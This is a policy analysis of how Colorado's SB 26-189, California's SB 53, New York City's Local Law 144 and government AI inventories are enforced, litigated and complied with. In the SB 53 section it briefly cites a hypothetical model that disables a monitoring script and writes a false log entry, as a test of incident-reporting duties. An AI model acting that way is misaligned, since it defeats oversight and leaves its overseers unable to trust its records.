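To enforce an AI law, a state has to prove each fact that the law's definitions require, usually by showing that it is more likely true than not. If the state cannot prove one of them, it loses the case. Proving a case will be harder under Colorado's law than under most, because whether the law covers a tool depends on what happened in each decision.

### The elements of a Colorado case

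Suppose that in 2027 the employer with 200 applicants interviews 20, rejects the other 180 and never tells anyone that a tool scored them. To win a case under SB 26-189, the bill that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026, the attorney general would have to establish these elements:

| Element | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer does business in Colorado, and the applicants count as consumers | Business records, applicants' addresses | State, employer |
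| The tool processes personal data, and its output guides or assists decisions about people | Product documents, vendor contract | Vendor, employer |
| The decision related to a covered domain | Job advertisement | Anyone |
| The output materially influenced the decision | Score logs, record of the files the recruiter opened, her notes | Vendor, employer |
| The applicant suffered an adverse outcome | Rejection email | Applicant, employer |
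| The employer gave no notice or explanation | Application page, sent messages | Employer, applicant |

Most of these are easy to prove in a hiring case. The attorney general also does not have to show that the employer meant to hide anything, because the bill makes any violation a deceptive trade practice, even if the company did not know it was breaking the law.

Material influence is the hardest element to prove, and private companies hold the best evidence of it. The vendor of an online ranking tool will often have the score logs on its own servers, while the employer has the recruiter's notes. The bill requires both companies to keep records for at least three years. Its examples are version numbers, change logs and similar documents, not scores, but the employer's general duty as a deployer to keep what is "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" probably covers scores too.

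However, that duty applies only to deployers, and a company is a deployer only if its tool materially influences decisions. An employer that believes its tool is outside the law may keep no records, which makes it hard to check whether the employer was right. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules listed what a deployer must record when a rejected applicant asks for a human review, including the reviewer's training, the times, the evidence and written reasons. The list did not cover the recruiter's original decision, which determines whether the law applies.

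A case against the vendor depends more on sales documents. The attorney general would have to show that someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence such decisions, and that the vendor failed to supply the required documentation. A brochure and a contract may be enough to prove the first point. If the vendor made only a component, it can avoid liability by showing that another company built the component into a covered tool without the vendor's actual knowledge.

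The two companies may also blame each other. An employer must give a rejected applicant only those details of the tool and its data that the developer has supplied. If the employer says it never received the documents and the developer says it sent them, the attorney general may have to investigate both.

### How the presumption shifts the burden

Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove why a recruiter rejected a particular person, which often only the recruiter knows. Colorado's rules presume that the tool materially influenced the decision once the attorney general proves simpler facts, chiefly that the tool scored the applicant and that the recruiter looked at the score before deciding. The attorney general can use a log to prove both. The employer then has to produce evidence that the score made little or no difference.

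If the log shows that the recruiter opened only 60 of the 180 rejected files, the employer can offer almost no rebuttal for the other 120 applicants. For the 60, it can point to the time she spent on each file and to notes that give reasons unrelated to the score. The presumption also reduces the advantage of keeping no records, because an employer without them may have little except the recruiter's testimony to rebut the presumption.

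Some presumptions shift more of the burden than others. Under Colorado's ordinary rules of evidence for civil cases, a presumption requires the other side to produce some evidence, but the party that began with the burden of proof keeps it. If the recruiter testifies credibly that she ignored the score, the attorney general would still have to persuade the court that she had not ignored it. The August draft was stricter about the human review that applicants can request. A deployer that claims a review would not be commercially reasonable "bears the burden of demonstrating" this with specific evidence.

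The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) expected that companies could rebut the presumption more easily under Standard 2, the draft test the attorney general chose. An employer with thorough documentation therefore has a good chance of rebutting it.

The August draft also made some violations easier to prove. A deployer that could not explain how its tool influenced a decision would break the law for that reason alone. An employer could not defend an uninformative letter by saying the vendor's model was too complicated to understand.

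### Cure periods, penalties and priorities

Before suing a company, Colorado's attorney general must send it a notice of violation if he considers a cure possible. The company then has 60 days to fix the problem. The attorney general can skip this step if he can show that the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The right to cure expires on 1 January 2030.

It is unclear what counts as a cure. An employer can send 180 late explanations, but it can't notify applicants before a decision it has already made or reopen a job that someone else has filled. The attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, so he could treat a missing explanation as curable but not a missing advance notice.

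The bill takes its penalties from the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, under which a court may impose up to $20,000 per violation and count each affected consumer as a separate violation. The maximum for 180 applicants is therefore $3.6 million. A court would probably impose much less for a first offence, but even a tenth of that sum would be more than the cost of sending the letters.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. District attorneys can usually enforce the state's consumer protection law, but not these duties. Applicants can't sue under the bill, though they can still sue for discrimination under other laws. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days of work a week, for a law covering seven areas of life. The department can also use its existing staff,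 but it will have to choose its cases carefully.

According to Crenshaw's comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a cover letter with the October draft rules said that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw objected that the statement defines neither term and does not bind future decisions. He asked that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules are published, or that the policy become part of the rules. At the October hearing, other business groups also complained about the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

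Crenshaw is right that companies can't rely on the statement. Attorney General Phil Weiser's second and last consecutive term ends in January 2027, just as the law takes effect, and his successor may have other priorities. The policy may also leave the cure period largely unused. If the state pursues only intentional violations, it won't have to offer a cure in most of its cases, and it may never contact employers who were merely careless. From 2028 the attorney general must report the number of cases brought and cures offered each year, which will show whether this has happened.

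### What California must prove under SB 53

Under SB 53, California's attorney general must first show that the developer passed the computation threshold and, for the main duties, the revenue threshold. Computing and financial records can prove both. The rest of what the attorney general must prove depends on the duty.

| Duty | What would show a violation | Does it need a judgement about catastrophic risk? |
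|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document is missing or omits a required topic | No |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | The report is missing or incomplete | No, unless its risk summary is in dispute |
| Follow the framework | Internal test records differ from what the framework promised | Only if the promise depends on the level of risk |
| Report incidents on time | Internal logs show an earlier date of discovery | Yes for deception by a model, usually no for injuries after a loss of control |
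| Not mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Internal assessments contradict public statements | Often |

An official can check the first two duties from the developer's website in an afternoon. The duty to follow the framework is harder to check from outside because test records are confidential. Enforcement also depends on how the company worded its framework. An official can easily enforce "We will run these five tests before release," but could prove almost no violation of "we will test as appropriate."

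The duty to report a model's deception is the hardest to enforce. In the earlier example, a model disables a monitoring script and writes a false log entry. The state would have to prove that the model did this outside a test, that the developer discovered it more than 15 days before reporting it, and that the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Proving the last point would require expert witnesses, who would probably disagree. The best evidence would be what the developer's safety staff wrote at the time, but a company that understands this may discourage them from keeping written records. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the authorities, and the state may depend on them.

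SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model, so the attorney general never has to prove that a model was too dangerous to release. This makes the law much easier to enforce than SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It also limits the state to cases about what a company published, reported or promised.

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The law doesn't give companies time to fix a violation before they can be penalized. Its penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

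### The constitutional rule against vague laws

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids the government to punish people under a law that is too vague. The Fourteenth Amendment applies this rule to the states. The Supreme Court's main reasons for the rule in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) were that people need a reasonable opportunity to know what the law prohibits and that officials need standards that keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily.

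A law can satisfy the rule against vagueness without setting numerical thresholds. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. Courts are also more tolerant when the penalties are civil rather than criminal, and they take account of agency rules that narrow a vague term. They are stricter when a law may restrict speech.

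These principles favour Colorado. SB 26-189 regulates businesses, its penalties are civil, and the attorney general has issued rules on what "materially influence" means. The test for developers also resembles the wording in *Hoffman Estates*, because it depends on how someone marketed or configured the product.

A company attacking the law would do better to cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate how risky the ordinary version of a crime was. It also rejected the idea that a vague law is valid just because some conduct clearly falls within it. But the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real events. A judge who asks whether a score influenced one woman's rejection is considering a real event. "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 is more vulnerable to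 a vagueness challenge because it concerns disasters that have not happened, although a judge would still be assessing a particular model and what it did.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket, lists six claims under four parts of the Constitution. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups them into these theories:

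- The Act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating between viewpoints.
- It regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.
- Its key provisions were too vague.
- It violated the Equal Protection Clause.

xAI's speech claim was partly about Grok's answers, which the company said the Act would change by making Grok "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, as quoted in The Colorado Sun. xAI also claimed that the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" are vague, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. It said vague terms invite arbitrary enforcement when a single official enforces the law.

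xAI's vagueness claim was stronger for "historical discrimination" than for the first two terms. The 2024 Act defined those two at length, so xAI had to argue that the definitions were inadequate. A company would have needed to know what "historical discrimination" meant to use the Act's exemption for using AI to increase diversity or redress such discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its complaint, the department said companies would adjust their systems until differences between groups disappeared, which would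 itself mean treating people according to race or sex.

The argument is right that an employer fearing liability for unequal results may look for a quick way to equalise them. But the Act required reasonable care, not equal results, and the employer could instead drop a criterion that did not predict job performance. No court has ruled on the argument.

Three days after the intervention, a magistrate judge suspended the case because legislators were about to change the law. His order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, bars Weiser from starting any investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order covers the 2024 Act and any replacement enacted in the 2026 session, including SB 26-189, and is not limited to violations by xAI.

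Colorado's new law will therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 with no one able to enforce it, unless the court rules or changes its order first. If the court ruled on 1 March, for example, violations up to 15 March would be protected. In that case, an employer that rejected 180 people without notice in January would never face a penalty for it under this law. Weiser accepted a pause willingly. In their joint motion, quoted by StateScoop, the parties said he did not intend to enforce the Act or its replacement until he had finished making rules.

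xAI must file its request, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days of the final adoption of those rules. Weiser reportedly adopted them on 19 November, which puts the deadline at 17 December 2026. The docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no ruling on any of the claims.

The repeal has removed most of what xAI attacked. SB 26-189 contains none of the three terms the company called vague, has no exemption for diversity, and doesn't require companies to prevent disparate impact. xAI could bring a new vagueness claim against "non-de minimis" or "commercially reasonable", and it could argue that the required notices and documents are compelled speech. Courts are usually lenient about laws that make companies disclose plain facts about their own products.

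xAI may also struggle to show that the new law affects it. If nobody has marketed, configured or sold Grok for consequential decisions, the company may have no duties to challenge. The federal government's position is weaker too. The court let it join under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that applies to equal protection cases, and that claim has lost its main targets.

### The executive order and federal preemption

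The intervention was part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against those that his administration considers burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them.

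An executive order can't cancel a state law. Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law only if Congress passes a statute to that effect or a federal agency makes a rule under powers Congress has given it. The order therefore asked for a legislative proposal and directed two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers displace some state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the xAI intervention to this order and to a national legislative framework the administration published in March 2026.

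Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption statute. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still expected the duties in Colorado and California to begin on 1 January.

The pressure continued after Colorado changed its law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Laws that only require disclosure are less exposed to this criticism but not safe, because in the executive order the administration also objects to state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. It could make that argument against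 both SB 53 and SB 26-189.

### Are precise definitions easier to enforce?

Once the state has the records, it can easily prove that a developer crossed a numerical threshold, but developers can also easily stay below one. A developer that stops training at 9.9×10^25 operations is outside SB 53, although its model is probably no less dangerous than one trained with slightly more. The attorney general cannot enforce SB 53 against that developer, even if an email shows that the company chose the figure to avoid the law.

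A broad term like "materially influence" can cover that kind of evasion. It still applies if an employer has a recruiter click "reject" 180 times without opening a file. But a state with little money for enforcement can't litigate many cases about what influenced a recruiter. It will probably choose obvious ones, such as when a recruiter rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading their files, and leave most side-by-side reviews alone.

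A law can define its scope precisely and still have vague duties, or the reverse. SB 53 uses numbers to define which companies it covers, so California's attorney general will seldom have to argue about whether it applies to a company. But its duty to report deception depends on a disputed judgement about risk. The scope of Colorado's law is uncertain, but its main duties, such as sending a letter within thirty days, are fairly clear, so the state's attorney general will seldom have to argue about whether a company sent its letters.

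Specific wording may keep a company from arguing that a law is vague, but a company with enough at stake can still sue on other grounds. Minnesota banned AI tools that add realistic "intimate parts" to pictures of people, a much narrower subject than algorithmic discrimination, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims, with no separate claim of vagueness. In September 2026 the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

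Attaching a precise test to a broad one is more useful. Colorado's presumption lets the state begin with facts from a log, but the legal question is still whether the score mattered. The EU does something similar for general-purpose models. It presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. A developer that stopped training at 9.9×10^24 operations would avoid the presumption but could still come under the rules for models with systemic risk.

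## How companies and public agencies respond to the definitions

When a company isn't sure whether an AI law covers its product, it can comply anyway, ignore the law, change the product or stop using it. Its choice depends on the wording of the definition, the cost of complying and the chance that anyone will enforce the law.

### When complying is worth the cost

Suppose it costs a company C to comply. If it does nothing, it pays a penalty L only if a regulator pursues it, which has probability q, and then establishes that the law covers it, which has probability p. A company that cares only about money will comply if

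C < p × q × L

Suppose complying costs $150,000 and the penalty is $2 million. The table shows how likely enforcement has to be before complying is cheaper than risking the penalty. The last column shows the same threshold for a minor duty, such as a notice to applicants, that costs $10,000.

| Company's position | p | Performs the $150,000 duty if q exceeds | Performs the $10,000 duty if q exceeds |
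|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly covered | 1 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Unclear | 0.5 | 15% | 1% |
| Probably outside | 0.1 | 75% | 5% |

If the regulator pursues one company in ten, the clearly covered company expects to lose $200,000 by doing nothing, so it complies. The company whose coverage is unclear expects to lose only $100,000, so it takes the risk, although the law may well cover it. Economists call this under-compliance. All three companies send the notice, and when the one that probably doesn't have to sends it, that is over-compliance. So at the same level of enforcement, a vague law may lead companies to neglect its expensive duties and to perform cheap ones that don't apply to them.

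A company that is probably not covered by the law will comply with an expensive duty only if enforcement is very likely or the penalty is very large. If the penalty is $20 million, a 7.5% chance of enforcement is enough to justify complying. Large, well-known companies are therefore more likely than small ones to over-comply, because regulators watch them more closely and they have more to lose.

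Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed these effects in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). A company that might escape liability has less reason to be careful. But if extra care also makes liability less likely, the company may take more care than the law requires. They found that over-compliance is more likely when the uncertainty is fairly small, because a little extra care then removes most of the risk of liability.

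A company can often lower p by changing how it uses a tool. Suppose q is 20%, and the company in the unclear position faces an average cost of $200,000 if it does nothing and $150,000 if it complies fully. It could instead spend $60,000 on recruiters who review every application properly. If this lowers p to 0.1, expected penalties are $40,000 and the total cost is $100,000. A pretence of review might cost only $5,000. If the regulator can't tell the difference, the total falls to $45,000, and the company has no financial reason to pay for real review. If the pretence lowers p only to 0.3, the total is $125,000 and real review is cheaper. The effect of a definition that exempts human review therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator can tell real review from pretence.

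The cost of finding out what the law means also matters. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. A rule therefore costs less overall when the same question comes up often. If 1,000 employers each pay a lawyer $20,000 to learn whether a law covers the same kind of ranking tool, they spend $20 million on a question a regulator could have answered once for all of them.

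The formula leaves out a good deal. Companies rarely know p or q, and the two are not independent, because regulators prefer clear cases and seldom pursue doubtful ones. A right to cure, such as Colorado's, can reduce the penalty for a first violation to little more than the cost of complying late. But a company may also lose customers or face a discrimination suit in addition to a fine, and many managers obey laws without calculating anything. The model predicts which way companies will move when a law changes better than it predicts how many will comply.

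### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it offers the longest record of how employers respond. Its Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the definition, which covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On its own, this wording could cover much ordinary recruiting software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed it by rule. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

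- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a different conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

Each year, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate how the tool's results differ by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

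The second condition makes the law easy to avoid. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and experience and an interview 30% each. The law covers the tool because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the law no longer covers the tool, although the score still decides many close cases. The employer doesn't have to report the change to anyone.

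In *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known study of compliance, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found published audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures can't show how widespread evasion was, because the investigators couldn't see which employers used a covered tool. If only 5% of the 391 employers used one, about 20 had to publish an audit and nearly all of them did. If half used one, about 195 had to publish an audit and more than nine in ten broke the law. The "null compliance" in the paper's title refers to this problem, that the absence of an audit doesn't show a violation. An employer that publishes nothing may have no tool, a tool with too little weight in its decisions to be covered, or a covered tool that it is hiding. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to see how the employer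 makes its decisions.

The published audits may also give too favorable a picture of the tools in use, even if every auditor is honest, because an employer sees the results before it has to publish them. If the audit shows a large gap between groups, the employer has a new reason to conclude that its recruiters never gave the score the most weight. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 and described extensive difficulties in identifying them. That is more than *Null Compliance* found, as expected from a wider search, but still few for a city with so many employers.

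### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, which were hard to file. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

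Even a helpline that worked perfectly would probably have received few complaints. An applicant can't complain about a missing audit unless she knows that a tool scored her, and an employer that ignores the law won't tell her. So a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

The auditors also repeated a department review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors and how the companies posted the results. These are not court findings, and one company may account for several of the potential violations.

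All 32 companies had already published audits, so this check examined some of the more compliant employers and missed those that published nothing. An employer that publishes a flawed audit gives the city much more to criticise than one that publishes nothing, so publishing can raise q in the model. A company near the boundary of the definition therefore has a reason to decide that it falls outside and publish nothing.

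The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, although these recommendations were the most likely to reach employers that disclose nothing.

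Enforcement may become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them. The advice covers many other subjects, including subscriptions and personalised prices, so it doesn't show that hiring tools will be a priority.

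More enforcement could considerably increase compliance. The first violation costs $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day can count as a separate violation, so an employer that used a covered tool for 100 days without an audit could owe up to $149,000. With a 1% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is $1,490, which is unlikely to persuade an employer to hire an auditor, but a 20% chance raises it to $29,800, which might be enough.

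### California's inventory of its own systems

California passed a law in 2023 that requires its Department of Technology to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. The definition covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A system can meet the definition even if it isn't the main basis for the decision or a human reviews its output.

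The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for its first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, and 198 replied. None declared a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

Reporters soon found reasons to doubt this. The corrections department scores most prisoners on their likelihood of reoffending, partly with a tool called COMPAS (CalMatters, 2025). The state's employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. Around the end of 2020, after using the software, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of those claims later turned out to be legitimate. Both systems very likely at least assisted decisions with a significant effect.

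The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law and that his department knew only what they reported. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing similar systems in state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. That could explain part of the difference between the estimate and what agencies reported, but it does not account for systems already in use.

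The second inventory, in June 2026, had a different result. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

- COMPAS, which corrections staff use to plan prisoners' rehabilitation
- a second tool that predicts reoffending from age, sex and criminal record
- a system that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end a person's parole
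- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in university examinations
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written coursework
- the Thomson Reuters fraud software

The definition had not changed, and several of these systems were not new. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The technology department attributed the higher number to more thorough checking, including meetings in which it questioned agencies about their systems. The earlier list was therefore empty, despite the broad definition, mostly because nobody checked the agencies' answers.

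The model doesn't explain the first result very well. The inventory requires a description of each system, which takes some staff time but little else, and an agency has no profits to protect. Embarrassment may have played a part. Before the second inventory, the employment department had refused to say whether it still used the fraud software, arguing that the information could help criminals. Some officials may also have read "high-risk" in its everyday sense and thought a familiar tool with human oversight didn't qualify.

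Some agencies made the opposite mistake and reported systems that weren't high-risk. Ten agencies reported a high-risk system for the second inventory, and six later withdrew their reports. The withdrawn entries included a cybersecurity monitor, a tool for analysing legislative bills, two systems for transport research and camera software whose automated features were switched off. Most of these withdrawals look right, because the systems don't judge individuals. It is less clear whether the Department of Rehabilitation should have withdrawn its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system. The department said the system only compiles data, and the law excludes such systems. But the name and the short explanation don't show whether it also makes predictions about the department's clients.

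The California Department of Technology says it reviewed and interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system. This is a good way to remove harmless systems from the list, but it can't find systems that agencies never reported. To find those, the department could also interview a random sample of the agencies that reported nothing. If three of 30 had unreported systems, it could estimate that about a tenth of the rest did too, though with a sample that small the true share could easily be a quarter.

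New York City has a similar problem. City & State (2026) reports that another state audit faulted the city for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete.

### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

US federal agencies also classify their own systems, but they publish more of the results. A March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to identify AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025, and the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes the new approach as using a single "high-impact AI" category. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21* (2026) notes that the new policy put more emphasis on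 adopting AI but kept minimum safeguards for systems in this category.

Both OMB policies generally covered AI whose output is a "principal basis" for an action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. That test is narrower than California's "assist or replace" wording because it can exclude a score that an official weighs equally with other factors. OMB partly offset this by listing uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they conclude otherwise.

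Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Agencies classified another 110 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact".

Agencies rejected the presumption that a use was high-impact in those 110 cases. That is 20% of 555 cases if all 445 high-impact uses were on OMB's list of presumed uses, and a higher share if some were not. The rejections don't show that the agencies were wrong, because a broad list is bound to include some harmless uses. But outsiders can count these decisions and ask about them, which they can't do when a private employer in New York decides that its tool is outside the law.

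The growth in the total is harder to interpret, partly because sources disagree on the 2024 figure. Government Executive compares the 3,611 uses with 1,757 in 2024, an increase of 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 figure as roughly 2,133, an increase of about 69%. The number of reporting agencies also rose, and NASA reported many more uses than before. When FedScoop asked whether the increase reflected better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution replied that it was "probably both and also NASA".

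OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also changed the reporting rules. It lets agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form, because listing every use of such software would not be feasible. This is sensible for a program that transcribes meetings, but riskier for a general-purpose assistant, which one official may use to tidy emails and another to decide which benefit claims look suspicious. The agency should report the second use separately if it is high-impact, but it can do so only if it knows about that use.

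FedScoop also found that agencies differ substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Some of the variation must come from the work they do, since a hospital system makes more decisions about people's health than a space agency does. The rest may come from agencies interpreting "principal basis" differently.

### What California's narrower definition saved

California's privacy regulator estimated the cost of its rules before and after it narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to the "substantially replace" test. The narrower May 2025 draft also shortened the list of significant decisions and removed behavioural advertising and the training of ADMT as separate triggers for the rules.

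The estimated first-year cost of the whole package fell from about $3.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The ten-year estimate fell by about half, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). For the ADMT rules alone, Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports a saving of 83%.

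The 83% is the most relevant figure, but it isn't the effect of the words "substantially replace" alone, because the California Privacy Protection Agency changed the duties at the same time as the definition. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency also removed a requirement to evaluate certain identification and profiling technology and reduced the detail in notices, usually to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". The totals for the whole package are even less informative about the definition, because they include narrower rules on cybersecurity audits.

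It is also unclear how many businesses the narrower definition removed from the rules' coverage. Wilson Sonsini reports that the ADMT rules would apply to "significantly fewer" businesses but gives no number. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* lists 52,326 businesses, but that figure includes every business covered by the state's privacy statute, whether or not it uses ADMT, so it can't show the effect of the new definition.

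The official total of $4.8 billion over ten years averages about $92,000 for each of the 52,326 businesses, or $9,200 a year. The same form lists a typical business's ongoing costs as $20,431 a year. Both figures can be right only if many of the businesses have few of the duties. Multiplying the typical cost by the number of businesses gives more than $10 billion over ten years, over twice the official total.

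An employer may have to pay for careful human review of applications to stay outside the definition. The state's narrower definition saves money for employers whose recruiters already did this review. An employer that bought the tool to avoid that work replaces the cost of compliance with the cost of review, unless it only pretends to review the applications.

The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but the benefit it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime. It assigned no dollar value to an applicant's right to know that software rejected her, which is the kind of benefit that a narrower ADMT definition reduces. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether narrowing the definition was worthwhile. The agency says it may revisit the threshold in later rules, and it would then need to estimate what applicants lose as well as what businesses save.

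### Redesign, human review and withdrawal

Much less evidence exists about companies that change or abandon their tools because of these definitions. Companies rarely announce that they altered a product to avoid a law, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many do.

Some AI companies have changed their terms. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its usage policies to forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Its list of areas is much like those in AI laws. It includes employment, housing, credit, insurance and education, as well as "product safety components", a phrase close to the EU's. The similarity doesn't prove that legislation prompted the change, since a company might reasonably want human review anyway. The policy lets customers decide how thorough the review should be.

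Law firms have encouraged employers to examine how they use each tool. DLA Piper advises them to analyse how much weight a tool's output has in practice, because that determines whether Local Law 144 applies. An employer can use this analysis to identify which tools need an audit or which weights to change. The advice suggests that lawyers consider the law's boundary important, but it doesn't show what their clients did.

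Some New York employers may have stopped using AI hiring tools, a reaction reported in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefit depends on the tool and what replaces it. The article mentions one tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Applicants are better off without that tool, but they may be worse off if an employer replaces a carefully tested one with a recruiter's first impressions, which no law requires anyone to audit.

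It can be hard to tell why an organisation withdrew an AI tool. For example, in spring 2025 a California State University campus began developing a customised chatbot to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, but the university ended the project in October 2025. The state's inventory does not include a reason. The chatbot may just have worked badly, but people could cite the case as evidence that legal uncertainty blocks useful tools or that the law stops risky ones, depending on whether they oppose or support regulation.

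The same inventory has better evidence on human review because agencies had to describe their safeguards. Parole agents may depart from the software's recommendation, but they must justify doing so in writing. The inventory lists no such requirement for agents who follow the recommendation. The corrections department also monitors how closely staff follow one of the recommendations. An agent with a heavy caseload therefore has an obvious reason to agree with the software, even though she has full authority to overrule it.

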